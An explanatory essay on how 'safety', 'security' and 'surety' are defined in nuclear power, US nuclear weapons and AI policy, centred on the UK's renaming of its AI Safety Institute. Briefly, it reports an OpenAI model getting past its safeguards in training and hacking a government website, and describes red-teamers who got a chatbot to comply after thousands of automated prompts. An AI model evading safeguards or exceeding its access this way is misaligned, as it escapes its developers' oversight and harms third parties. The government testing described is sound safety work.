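# Safety, security and surety: the nuclear vocabulary and the renaming of AI safety institutes

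## What "safety" and "security" mean, and why the choice of word matters

On 14 February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference and promised, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change".

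"Safety" and "security" both mean protection from harm, and people use them interchangeably in everyday English. Engineers often need to distinguish them because different teams handle each. Nuclear engineers use "safety" for preventing accidents and limiting the damage, and "security" for preventing theft, sabotage and other hostile acts. The United States nuclear weapons programme adds "surety", which covers both, along with control over who can use a weapon.

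Even engineers use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions and compared usage across the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks. They found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors and warned that such ambiguities waste time and leave gaps in the risks that designers cover. People who work on AI policy use both words even less consistently.

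### Telling the words apart by cause and by direction

The most common way to separate safety from security is by cause, with accidents treated as safety matters and deliberate attacks as security matters. Havtil, which regulates the Norwegian petroleum industry, makes this distinction for the industry in *Security* (2023). The conference abstract *Safety and Security* reports that several scholars do the same, and adds that intentional harm always involves an aggressor who must be taken into account.

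The aggressor makes a practical difference because people who mean harm, unlike a worn valve, can adapt to the defences they meet, as experts at IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, point out. *Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 paper on the nuclear industry by Clements and StJohn-Green, gives the example of a plant with several backup pumps. An engineer who knows how often pumps fail can estimate the odds of all of them failing at once, which are tiny, but a saboteur who understands the plant can make it happen.

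Clements and StJohn-Green also quote a different test, from software engineering, which separates the two terms by the direction of harm. Safety means that "the system must not harm the world", and security means that the world must not harm the system. They distrust this formula because it is so neat. It suggests that a safety team and a security team, working separately, will together cover everything and never interfere with each other, but neither is true without active coordination. Safety analysts generally assume that the plant stays as its designers drew it, while an attacker is very likely to change it. Defenders change it too, because a software patch that closes a security hole also alters the system that the safety analysts approved.

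A fire door has to provide both safety and security, and the two can conflict. During a fire, anyone inside must be able to open it immediately without a key. At other times, it must keep burglars out. A bar that opens the door only from the inside does both jobs reasonably well. If a caretaker chains the bar after a break-in, the door becomes more secure, but people inside can no longer escape through it in a fire.

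The two tests agree about the door but disagree about a flood at a power station. The flood is a safety matter by cause, because nobody intends it, but a security matter by direction, because the harm runs from the world into the system. IRSN's experts count external natural events as safety concerns, along with equipment failures and human error. In this respect, nuclear practice classifies by cause. This matters when the nuclear terms are applied to AI, where much of the trouble lies in cases on which the tests disagree.

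### What "security" can mean in AI

Four terms for AI risks need a definition before the two words can be applied to them.

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to run a fraud or plan a chemical attack. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or taking actions, that its developers and users did not intend. In an incident that came to light in September 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

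In AI policy, loss of control means that a system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control. Kyle (2025) came close to this idea in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days after the renaming. Citing that year's International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Theft of model weights is a more familiar crime. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

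| Risk | Sorted by cause | Sorted by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Security: a thief acts on purpose | Security: the harm falls on the system |
| Misuse | Security: a person acts on purpose | Safety: the system does harm to people |
| Misalignment | Safety: no person intended the harm | Safety: the system does harm to people |
| Loss of control | Depends on what led to it | Safety: the system does harm to people |

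The tests give different results for misuse, which is also what British ministers talked about most when they chose the new name. Misalignment is harder to classify in practice than it looks in the table. No hostile person causes it, so by cause it belongs with accidents. But an AI agent that tries one route after another past a barrier is more like IRSN's adaptable intruder than a worn valve, and the methods engineers use to estimate random failures will be of little help in assessing it.

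A further difficulty is that "AI security" has three meanings in current use, and people slide between them, often within a page.

"Security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, such as theft of the weights or tampering with a model or its computers. This is cyber security applied to AI. It can also mean protecting people from those who misuse AI, in which case the system may be working exactly as built and the danger comes from the user. National security is a field of government more than a kind of risk, with its own agencies and budgets. A problem usually falls within it because of the scale of the threat to the country, so a failing electricity grid can qualify whether the cause was an enemy or a software fault.

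The British announcement contains all of them. It names the National Cyber Security Centre as the national authority on cyber security, "including AI". It sets up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also presents national security as a pillar of the government's programme, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner. Some problems fall into two categories. For example, a terrorist getting a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon is both a case of misuse and a national security problem.

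Outsiders therefore interpreted the change differently. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took "security" to mean cybersecurity, and contrasted it with a wider notion of safety that included misinformation from chatbots and effects on society. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described a turn towards harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign of a turn towards using AI in defence and national security.

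The TechRadar reading fits the announcement least well, because cyberattacks are only one item there in a list with weapons, fraud and child abuse. The Center for AI Policy's reading is more plausible, and it led the group to worry that an institute that looks only at misuse is like an aviation authority that checks the pilot and never the aeroplane. Kyle partly addressed that worry in his letter, where he told Parliament that the models themselves might be a source of danger, but he gave this only a single paragraph near the end, after a page about weapons, crime and the security services.

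### What a government AI institute does

The British AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It still uses both words on its home page, where it says governments have a critical role in making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It mainly examines powerful models, often before their developers release them, and reports what it finds.

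Much of this is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. *Un laboratorio del gobierno de Gran Bretaña busca los peligros que acechan*, in La Nación, describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to turn anthrax bacteria into a weapon. In *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of the same article, Satariano and Mozur add that the chatbot refused at first but complied after the team sent it thousands of automated prompts. The testers needed about six hours to extract hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. They report such findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the weaknesses. The institute has nearly 100 staff, including weapons inspectors, epidemiologists and codebreakers, and £360 million in government funding. Ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026.

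Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements. These looked fragile in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, "to help keep people safe". The Indian Express headlined its report of his remarks *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, still using "safety" to describe the institute's work twenty months after the renaming.

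Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. Most of these bodies work at least partly in a language other than English, and that language may not have separate words for "safety" and "security".

### Languages with one word for both

Clements and StJohn-Green tell a story about specialists who prepared a talk on nuclear security for senior managers of nuclear facilities, who knew safety engineering well but very little about security. A translator put the slides into Spanish, which has the single word *seguridad* for both ideas. At the rehearsal, someone noticed that the translation had lost the point of the talk. Clements and StJohn-Green imagine that a manager confused in this way might refuse money for guards and computer protection because "Seguridad is already funded", or assume that one official with *seguridad* in the job title is responsible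 for both.

They list Portuguese (*segurança*), Russian (*безопасность*, bezopasnost), Swedish (*säkerhet*) and Danish (*sikkerhed*) as languages that use one word for both safety and security, and Spiekermann adds German (*Sicherheit*). The Center for AI Policy notes that Chinese speakers also use one word, *ānquán* (安全), for both ideas, including when they talk about AI.

Languages without separate everyday words for safety and security can still distinguish the two. The entry for nuclear security in the European Union's multilingual thesaurus, listed on the Finnish vocabulary service ONKI as *sécurité nucléaire*, shows how specialists do this. In Spanish they add an adjective and write *seguridad física nuclear*, "physical nuclear security". In Swedish they write "physical protection". German and Danish specialists use a related noun, *Sicherung* or *sikring*, instead of the everyday one.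 This works in a technical manual, but less well in a headline or on an office door, where there is seldom room for the adjective and readers may not know why it is there.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but its usage is more confusing than that of Spanish. In ordinary speech, according to a fact sheet from Energethique, both words describe being out of danger, and their special meanings vary with company culture. In international nuclear usage, *sûreté* is safety and *sécurité* is security, as in the title of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA*. French law uses the words differently. IRSN's *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires* (2009) warns that *sécurité nucléaire* in a 2006 statute covers far more than the agency's term: accident prevention, radiation protection, measures against malicious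 acts, and emergency response to accidents. Tarride (2015) also treats *sécurité* as the umbrella term and *sûreté* as one part of it. A French official who reads that a body deals with *sécurité* therefore can't tell from the word alone whether its remit includes accidents.

In Spanish, the British institute's name is the *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*, both in La Nación and in Público's *Reino Unido alerta de que los modelos de OpenAI y Anthropic muestran* (2026). The old name translates word for word into the same phrase, so a Spanish reader would see no change unless the translator added an explanation.

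Chinese also uses one word, *ānquán* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". On the mainland, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, calls the institute 英国AI安全研究所. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *英國加碼AI安全投資 防範網攻與生物威脅* calls it AI安全研究院. The two names use different terms for "institute", but both contain *ānquán*. The Taiwanese article gives the English name in brackets, which is the reader's only hint of "security". It draws on the same Agence France-Presse news as the Straits Times report of October 2026. The English report describes more government spending on AI "safety", with the money going to the "Security" Institute, while the Chinese article uses *ānquán* both times.

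The Center for AI Policy goes too far, though, in calling English one of the few languages that separate the two ideas. Arabic also separates them. The Arabic version of Satariano and Mozur's article uses *amn* (أمن), or security, in the institute's name, but describes growing public concern about the *salāma* (سلامة), or safety, of AI. The Spanish version uses *seguridad* in both places.

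## Nuclear power: safety and security as separate disciplines

At a nuclear power station, safety and security are separate jobs with separate staff. Most safety staff are engineers, while security staff often come from the police or the armed forces. Both groups take their definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

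The IAEA convenes a panel of experts called the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG). The panel's first report on the relation between safety and security was *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), which nuclear specialists usually call INSAG-24.

### Safety, security and safeguards

The panel took its definitions of safety and security from the agency's 2007 safety glossary. Nuclear safety means keeping a plant in proper operating condition, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation hazards. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and "other malicious acts" involving nuclear material, other radioactive substances or the places that hold them.

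Safety is defined by an outcome, harm from radiation, while security is defined by a kind of behaviour, so one event can fall under both.

The IAEA acknowledged this in 2022, when it put the vocabulary of both fields into a joint glossary. In a note under each term, the agency warns that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. It says that security in general concerns intentional actions that could cause harm, while safety concerns the harmful effects of radiation "whatever the cause". On that reading, a saboteur who releases radiation creates both a safety and a security problem. The entry for safety also includes a passage from the agency's basic safety principles that counts malicious acts among the "incidents" safety deals with. The agency therefore uses safety as the broader term, although engineers may sort events by cause in their daily work, as IRSN's experts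 do.

The main definition of security also changed. It now refers to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", while the older wording about malicious acts remains as a second definition. Read literally, the new wording does not require malice. A technician who knowingly takes a shortcut through a locked area without permission has committed an intentional unauthorised act without meaning any harm.

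Safeguards, the third term, are meant to reveal whether a state is diverting its own nuclear material to weapons, whereas security measures protect the material from thieves. Inspectors' seals and surveillance equipment may also help to detect a theft, but they are not meant to prevent one. (AI companies use "safeguards" in an unrelated sense, for the restrictions they put on their models.) The 2010 panel left safeguards out of its analysis because most power stations offer little opportunity for diversion. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are a greater worry, as are the few power stations that use fresh fuel containing plutonium.

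The agency's powers also depend on which of the three words applies. A safeguards agreement gives it a legal right to inspect, but it has no such right over safety or security, where it writes guidance and sends reviewers to states that ask for them.

### Random failure and the intelligent opponent

Safety analysts begin with unintended events. The IAEA's panel lists earthquakes, tornadoes, floods, equipment failures, fires, broken pipes, loss of electric power, and human mistakes such as applying a procedure wrongly. Security analysts begin with a person who wants to steal something or cause damage and will try to get around any protection.

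This affects the mathematics. One of the definitions of risk in the IAEA's glossary is a sum over all the scenarios that analysts can think of:

R = Σ pᵢ × Cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i, and Cᵢ measures its consequences, such as the number of people it would injure. If engineers expect a pipe to burst once in 10,000 years and injure 50 people when it does, the pipe adds 0.005 injuries a year to the total. This method has critics even within safety work. The glossary calls it controversial to add up scenarios whose consequences differ widely, since a frequent small leak and a very rare catastrophe can have the same number.

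In security, the problem arises earlier, in estimating the likelihoods pᵢ. The glossary calls them "very unlikely to be quantifiable" because they usually depend on human decisions rather than random processes. They can also change as attackers adapt. If a plant strengthens its north gate, for example, an attack on the south gate becomes more likely.

Both disciplines therefore need a fixed reference event to design against, but they define it differently. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which two of the agency's advisory groups published in 2023, sets out the procedure for each. For safety, the plant's operator defines a "design basis accident", and the regulator reviews it. The operator must then show, on cautious assumptions, that this accident would have no unacceptable radiological effect inside or outside the plant. Analysts can often estimate the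 frequency of such events. Some states, for instance, include in the design basis a level of ground shaking with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

For security, the government writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers the plant must be able to withstand: how many there are, what weapons and explosives they carry, what they know, and whether they have inside help. The government writes it because the operator does not have the intelligence reports. The government may revise the description when the political situation changes, so an operator's defences can become out of date even if nothing at the plant has changed.

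Security planners still depend heavily on safety engineers, whose analysis shows which pumps, cables and control systems an attacker would have to destroy to cause a release of radiation. The planners then put that equipment inside "vital areas" with an extra layer of protection. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) points out that safety analysts may exclude an accident because it is extremely improbable, even though a saboteur could cause it, as with the backup pumps that all fail at once. Somebody therefore has to review the excluded scenarios for sabotage risks.

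The IAEA's two advisory groups see some promise in applying probabilistic methods to security and want more work on it. This seems plausible for estimating what happens after an attack. If an intruder wrecks one pump, engineers can estimate the odds that an undamaged one will start. But the methods still don't estimate how likely an attack is.

### Measures that help both, and measures that conflict

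The containment building, a steel and reinforced concrete structure around the reactor, is the panel's main example of a measure that serves both aims. It keeps radioactive material in during an accident and shields the reactor from attackers during an assault. WENRA, a group of European nuclear regulators, makes the same point in *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), using the threats of tornado debris and a deliberate aircraft crash.

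Duplicate equipment can also help both safety and security. Safety engineers require that a safety system keep working after any single component fails, which usually means installing at least two of each important component. An attacker then has to destroy several targets instead of one. But duplication helps much less if, for example, two pumps are in the same room and one employee has the key. WENRA's regulators therefore want strict physical separation between duplicates, along with access controls. Separation protects against fires, floods and hostile insiders.

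Barriers are the standard example of a conflict, and the problem is that of the chained fire door: whatever delays intruders can also delay firefighters and trap workers. The IAEA's panel gives several other cases:

| Measure | Intended benefit | Possible harm to the other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Firing positions for guards | Security: guards can defend the plant | Shots may hit safety equipment or cut off the way to it |
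| Heavy bunkers around equipment | Security: attackers cannot easily reach it | Staff cannot easily reach it for maintenance either |
| Keeping staff out of some areas during an attack | Security: guards control the area | Staff may need those areas to keep the reactor safe |
| Fast entry and exit in an emergency | Safety: rescuers get in and workers get out | An intruder may use the same route |
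| Cutting power to an area for maintenance | Safety: staff can service equipment | Surveillance systems may lose power too |

The panel thinks that specialists from both sides can solve many of these conflicts if they talk early enough. Where they cannot, it tells managers to choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a manager weighing a slower fire crew against an easier break-in has to compare a risk that engineers can estimate with one for which nobody has a probability. The choice depends on judgement, so it matters a good deal who takes part in it.

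That may be why the panel puts so much weight on organisation. It wants each site to have a single management structure with final responsibility for both safety and security. It also wants outside forces to consult the operator before they act inside the plant, and to follow procedures agreed in advance when there is no time to ask. It recommends joint exercises, such as one in which attackers enter the plant and try to cause an accident. This exercise begins as a security problem but very soon requires the safety staff.

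### Openness and secrecy

Safety engineers learn from other people's accidents. If a valve sticks at one plant, engineers at every similar plant want to know how and why, so that it doesn't happen to them. The general rule in safety is therefore to publish such findings, which also helps to reassure the public.

Security staff share information with as few people as they can. WENRA's regulators list examples of what to keep confidential, including the number of guards, their response times and the attack scenarios that planners have considered. The IAEA's panel adds that news of a malicious act might encourage imitators. The IAEA's 2024 report describes safety's habit as "need to share" and security's as "need to know", and observes that each profession tends to put its own habit first.

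Documents that matter to both professions are difficult to handle. A probabilistic safety assessment traces the combinations of failures that would lead to serious damage. Safety engineers use it to decide what to improve, but a saboteur could use it to choose targets. The 2010 panel would keep such details confidential even though they are safety information. According to the 2024 report, the public can often read all but a small part of a plant's safety assessment, while only a restricted group can see the security assessment.

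Secrecy also hinders security itself. The IAEA's two advisory groups complain that security specialists share too little for people to understand the threat or the principles for meeting it. Ordinary staff need to know something about the danger, or they won't take the rules seriously or notice a colleague behaving suspiciously. But briefing staff also informs any colleague who poses a threat. The 2024 report also warns against using confidentiality to withhold non-sensitive information that the public has an interest in knowing.

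After years of separate work, the two professions use the same words with different meanings. Both use "defence in depth" to mean several layers of protection, but safety engineers have in mind overlapping provisions that make up for one another's failures, while security planners start with deterring an attacker and go on to delaying one until help comes. The 2024 report describes the result as either a "dialogue of the deaf" or, when people use the same term and wrongly believe they agree, a false sense of security.

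### Two sets of rules

The agency's guidance broadly fits the usual history, in which safety rules matured first and security caught up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Treaties fit it less well.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked on safety standards since its foundation, but states regarded safety at their own plants as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. Within a year they agreed conventions on early notification and assistance, and they agreed two more in the 1990s. An international convention on protecting nuclear material entered into force in 1987, so binding security rules are about as old as binding safety rules.

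There was much less guidance on security. The agency published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972, and the 1975 version covered only the theft of nuclear material and its recovery. Specialists long assumed that the risk of a dangerous dose would deter anyone from stealing strong radioactive sources. Terrorists willing to die made that assumption untenable. After 2001, states negotiated a convention on nuclear terrorism and extended the older convention, both in 2005. The agency started a separate series of security publications in 2006. The 2010 panel still judged the security regime for power plants "far less developed" than the safety regime.

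The agency has one department for both subjects, but five specialist committees and a commission work on the safety standards, while a separate committee works on the security guidance. In 2009 a joint task force proposed merging the two series of publications in the long term, but this had not happened by 2023.

Joint work has been slow in other ways. Experts at a September 2019 forum expected the successor to the 2010 report within two years, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019). The successor appeared in April 2023. In it, the two advisory groups recommended that the agency produce a common glossary, which the agency had already published in 2022. The groups probably wrote the recommendation before then, since the report's treaty figures date from September 2021.

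The IAEA's advisers write that a distinct security culture was "necessary and useful" when security was the weaker discipline and needed building up. They now want closer coordination between safety and security and possibly, in the long run, a single culture. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each give safety, security and safeguards to one regulator, while Australia and France divide them between two bodies.

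The IAEA's 2024 report offers regulators a motto for deciding what to combine: "the same wherever possible, different wherever necessary". It also warns that common rules can become so general that they lose the expertise each field needs, and notes a tendency to alternate between harmonising and specialising. All of this rests on practitioners' experience, and the report presents its advice as expert opinion on which member states have not reached a consensus. The history supports giving a neglected discipline its own staff and rules for a time, but it gives less support to keeping safety and security permanently separate.

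### The Zaporizhzhia plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power station, Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Fighting has repeatedly cut the lines that supply it with electricity. In autumn 2025 the plant had no outside power for about a month and relied on emergency diesel generators. Its six reactors were shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the pumps that carry the heat away need power.

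If the cause determines the category, a power line brought down by shelling is a security problem, because the fighting is deliberate. But the 2010 panel lists loss of electric power as an unintended event, and the fuel heats up in the same way when a storm brings down the line. Safety engineers prepared for such a loss with backup generators and duplicate cooling systems.

Security planning is less useful when a foreign army seizes a plant. An operator's duty may extend only to the design basis threat, and the IAEA's advisory groups place an attack "similar to an act of war" beyond it. The state is supposed to respond to such an attack, and the IAEA's panel assumed in 2010 that it would assess the threat, send reinforcements and, if necessary, retake the plant by force. A foreign army now holds the Zaporizhzhia plant, and Ukraine could retake it only by fighting around its six reactors.

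Some power cuts there may not count as nuclear security events. The IAEA's definition requires an act "involving or directed at" nuclear material or a nuclear facility, and gunners who shell a distant substation to black out a town may not intend to affect the reactors. Sorting the event by cause would require knowing what the gunners intended. The plant's staff may never find out, and they do not need to know before they start the generators. For ordinary emergencies, WENRA's regulators already advise staff to treat an event as "cause agnostic until the initiator is confirmed", and this advice also fits a war well.

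Safety analysis has its own difficulties at Zaporizhzhia. Analysts estimate how often a plant will lose power from past experience of weather, wear and ordinary faults, and they assume that repair crews can reach the damage. In a war, several power lines may fail together, and crews may have to wait for the shooting to stop before repairing them.

In March 2022 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, set out seven conditions for nuclear plants in armed conflict. They cover the physical integrity of the plant, working safety and security systems, staff who can make decisions without undue pressure, power from outside, supply routes, radiation monitoring and contact with the regulator. The conditions describe what a plant needs, without separating accidents from attacks. The cause of the damage still mattered for repairs, since in October 2025 crews could mend the power lines only after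 the two sides had agreed to local ceasefires.

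## US nuclear weapons: what surety adds

Nobody wants a nuclear power station to release its radioactive material, so its safety and security staff are trying to prevent the same event. The designers of a nuclear weapon want it to explode, but only when the president orders it. That explosion would do the same physical damage as one that followed a plane crash or a mutiny, so "surety", which ordinarily means a guarantee, adds control over use to safety and security.

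### How the word came into use

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how American weapon designers adopted the parts of surety one after another. "S2C" stands for safety, security and control. Stevens was a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and mechanical parts of US warheads.

Reliability was the earliest concern. In the 1940s the country had enough uranium and plutonium for only a few bombs, so each one had to work. Designers at Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000, even though some parts were ordinary commercial ones, such as clockwork timers from kitchen ovens. They installed duplicate parts so that the bomb would still work if one failed.

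An accidental nuclear explosion was hardly a concern in peacetime, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb and were to insert it only on the way to a target. In the mid-1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the high explosive. This made better use of scarce material, but safety now depended on how likely a fire or crash was to set off a complete weapon. By the end of the decade the United States was placing weapons with its NATO allies, and officials began to worry that someone might deliberately use one without permission.

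As far as Stevens knows, an Army colonel was the first to use the word "surety", when his agency extended its work from weapon safety to other questions about nuclear weapons in Europe. This account rests on Stevens's memory alone. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads' design and production, then adopted the word. In 1984 the annual report to the president on nuclear weapon safety became a report on nuclear weapon surety. Sandia set up a Surety Assessment Center in 1991 and made it responsible for reliability as well as safety, security and control.

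Sandia later promoted surety as a general discipline for dangerous systems. Sandia Lab News (1998) reported that people from aviation safety, software and school security generally welcomed the idea. Some groups doubted it could add much to nuclear reactor operations, where engineers had worked on safety, security and reliability for decades.

### Rival definitions

The Department of Defense's rules start with its directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which replaced a 1996 directive that had "Safety Program" in its title. The 2013 directive defines surety as the safety, security and control measures that ensure there will be no accidents, incidents, unauthorised detonations or "degradation of weapon effectiveness". Only that last phrase covers reliability. The detailed procedures are in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which uses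 the same definition but still has "safety" in its title.

The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook describes surety as keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. According to a footnote, the US nuclear community has "no universally accepted definition" of the term. The handbook's *Glossary* (2020) has two entries for it. Both list safety, security and control, and add that a weapon's performance must not degrade.

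The U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Nuclear Surety* (2020) is inconsistent about what surety covers. It describes a programme for the "safety, security, and control" of nuclear weapons, but a page later calls surety the "capstone construct" for safety, security and reliability. *Safe, Secure, and Reliable*, in the Air Force safety magazine The Mobility Forum, lists safety, security, reliability and control as the four pillars of surety.

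Sandia National Laboratories' brochure *What is Surety* includes all four parts of surety. Its 2008 fact sheet, *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, does not list control as a separate part, although it does discuss keeping unauthorised people from detonating a weapon.

All these definitions include safety and security. They differ over the other two parts:

| Source | Control | Reliability |
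|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, directive | Yes | Only as no loss of effectiveness |
| Department of Defense, manual | Yes | Only as no loss of effectiveness |
| Department of Defense, handbook chapter | Yes | No |
| Department of Defense, handbook glossary | Yes | Only as no loss of performance |
| U.S. Air Force | In one passage | In another passage |
| The Mobility Forum | Yes | Yes |
| Sandia National Laboratories, brochure | Yes | Yes |
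| *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons* | Not separately | Yes |

The disagreement over control is mostly about labels, since everyone wants to stop unauthorised use and the shorter lists include this under safety or security. The disagreement over reliability matters more. Without reliability, almost everything under surety helps to prevent an unwanted explosion. Adding it extends the term to ensuring that the weapon explodes on command, so someone who promises "more surety" has not said which of the two will improve.

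### The four standards and the always/never rule

The Department of Defense's directive is more precise about what its surety programme must achieve. It sets four standards:

- A weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon, or prepare it for arming, without orders from the proper authority.
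- Nobody may do any of these things by mistake, either in normal conditions or in a credible accident.
- Weapons must have adequate security.

The standards require measures to "prevent" these events, but in the directive's glossary "prevent" means to minimise the possibility of something and "does not imply absolute assurance". None of the four standards requires a weapon to work when the president wants it to, although the sentence introducing them mentions carrying out the nuclear mission in a "reliable manner".

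People in the programme use a shorter version, the "always/never" rule. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. "Always" requires reliability, while "never" covers detonations caused by lightning, a careless technician, a thief or a disobedient officer. The handbook presents this rule as a plain statement of surety, so the rule includes reliability, which the handbook's three-part definition omits.

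It is easy to build a device that never detonates, or one that nearly always detonates when someone presses an unguarded button, but hard to satisfy both halves of the rule in one weapon. The U.S. Air Force calls this difficulty the "usability paradox". An enemy has to believe that American forces could use their weapons quickly, but no single person or mechanical fault can be allowed to set one off.

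### Why safety and reliability pull apart

Reliability often improves safety in everyday engineering, as reliable brakes do in a car. With a nuclear weapon, the two frequently conflict, because the safest thing a damaged weapon can do is stop working permanently.

The Department of Defense's handbook distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. A weapon must remain in full working order through the "normal environments" that designers specify, such as extremes of temperature, the jolt of a missile launch, or a drop of up to two inches in a container. In "abnormal environments", such as a plane crash, a lightning strike, a fire on a ship or a bullet strike, the weapon may become useless, but it must not produce a nuclear explosion, even if nobody is there to intervene.

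Sandia National Laboratories sorts the parts of surety by environment, with reliability for normal conditions, safety for abnormal ones, and security and use control for "malevolent" ones. This is slightly wrong by the handbook's account, because a weapon also has to be safe in normal conditions, including in wartime.

Simple arithmetic shows how the aims conflict. Suppose that a weapon's firing circuit has one electrical gate. The gate opens by mistake in one accident in 1,000, and fails to open when wanted in one launch in 1,000. (These figures are made up for the example.) A designer who adds a second gate behind it, equally good and fully independent, cuts the chance that both open in an accident to one in a million:

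1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

With two gates, either one can also stop a proper launch, so the weapon will be a dud about twice in 1,000 launches instead of once. The duplicate parts used in the 1940s had the opposite effect, because two parallel wires to a detonator give a bomb two chances to go off, whether the detonation is intended or accidental.

The extra gate in this example would have been unacceptable under the early target of one dud in 50,000. By the early 1950s the country was producing more nuclear material, and a committee relaxed the target to one in 100. Stevens presents this as a way to simplify design and production. The looser target also gave later designers far more room for safety devices that occasionally cause a dud.

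As a young Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens saw an incident that shows why knowing how a weapon works is not enough. Instructors had wired a fault into a training weapon, and a technician noticed a reading that meant the battery power had come on too early. He pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe, and the detonator wires fired. The training weapon held no live explosive, but the hundreds of pounds in a real one would have killed the crew. Pulling the plug was supposed to break the circuit. Nobody had foreseen that doing so at that moment would also remove a voltage that was keeping the firing circuit from triggering.

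### Strong links, weak links and slow explosives

Modern designers try not to depend on a technician's quick thinking. The Department of Defense's handbook describes a system that starts with a barrier to keep electrical energy, such as lightning or a power surge, away from the parts a weapon needs to detonate. Since the weapon must work on command, there has to be a way through the barrier, and the designers put a "strong link" there.

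A strong link works somewhat like an electrical combination lock. It opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, chosen because lightning and static electricity are extremely unlikely to imitate it. A wrong pattern makes the link lock up. Each modern firing system has two independent strong links with different patterns. One pattern has to come from a person and cannot be stored in the weapon, so it shows that somebody intends to use the weapon. The other usually comes from a sensor that detects whether the weapon is following its expected path. For a ballistic missile, that path includes leaving and re-entering the atmosphere, which would not happen to a warhead in a lorry fire.

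A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier or strong link. Designers therefore include a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. As a fire gets hotter, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Ideally the two sit side by side, so that the fire heats both equally. The weak link's early failure protects people, although reliability engineers would normally want to remove a part that breaks so easily.

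The high explosive around the nuclear core can explode in a crash even if the firing system does not activate, so American designs have to be "one-point safe". If the explosive goes off at any single point, as is expected in an accident, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Under the Department of Defense's manual, this protection must come from the nuclear design, not from a separate safing device.

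One-point safety does not stop ordinary explosive from scattering plutonium, which can cause cancer in people who breathe it in. This danger came to public attention after crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968. Some weapons therefore use "insensitive high explosive", which shock or heat is much less likely to set off. Some also have a fire-resistant shell to hold molten plutonium until firefighters can put out the fire. Insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive, so some warheads go without it to meet their military requirements.

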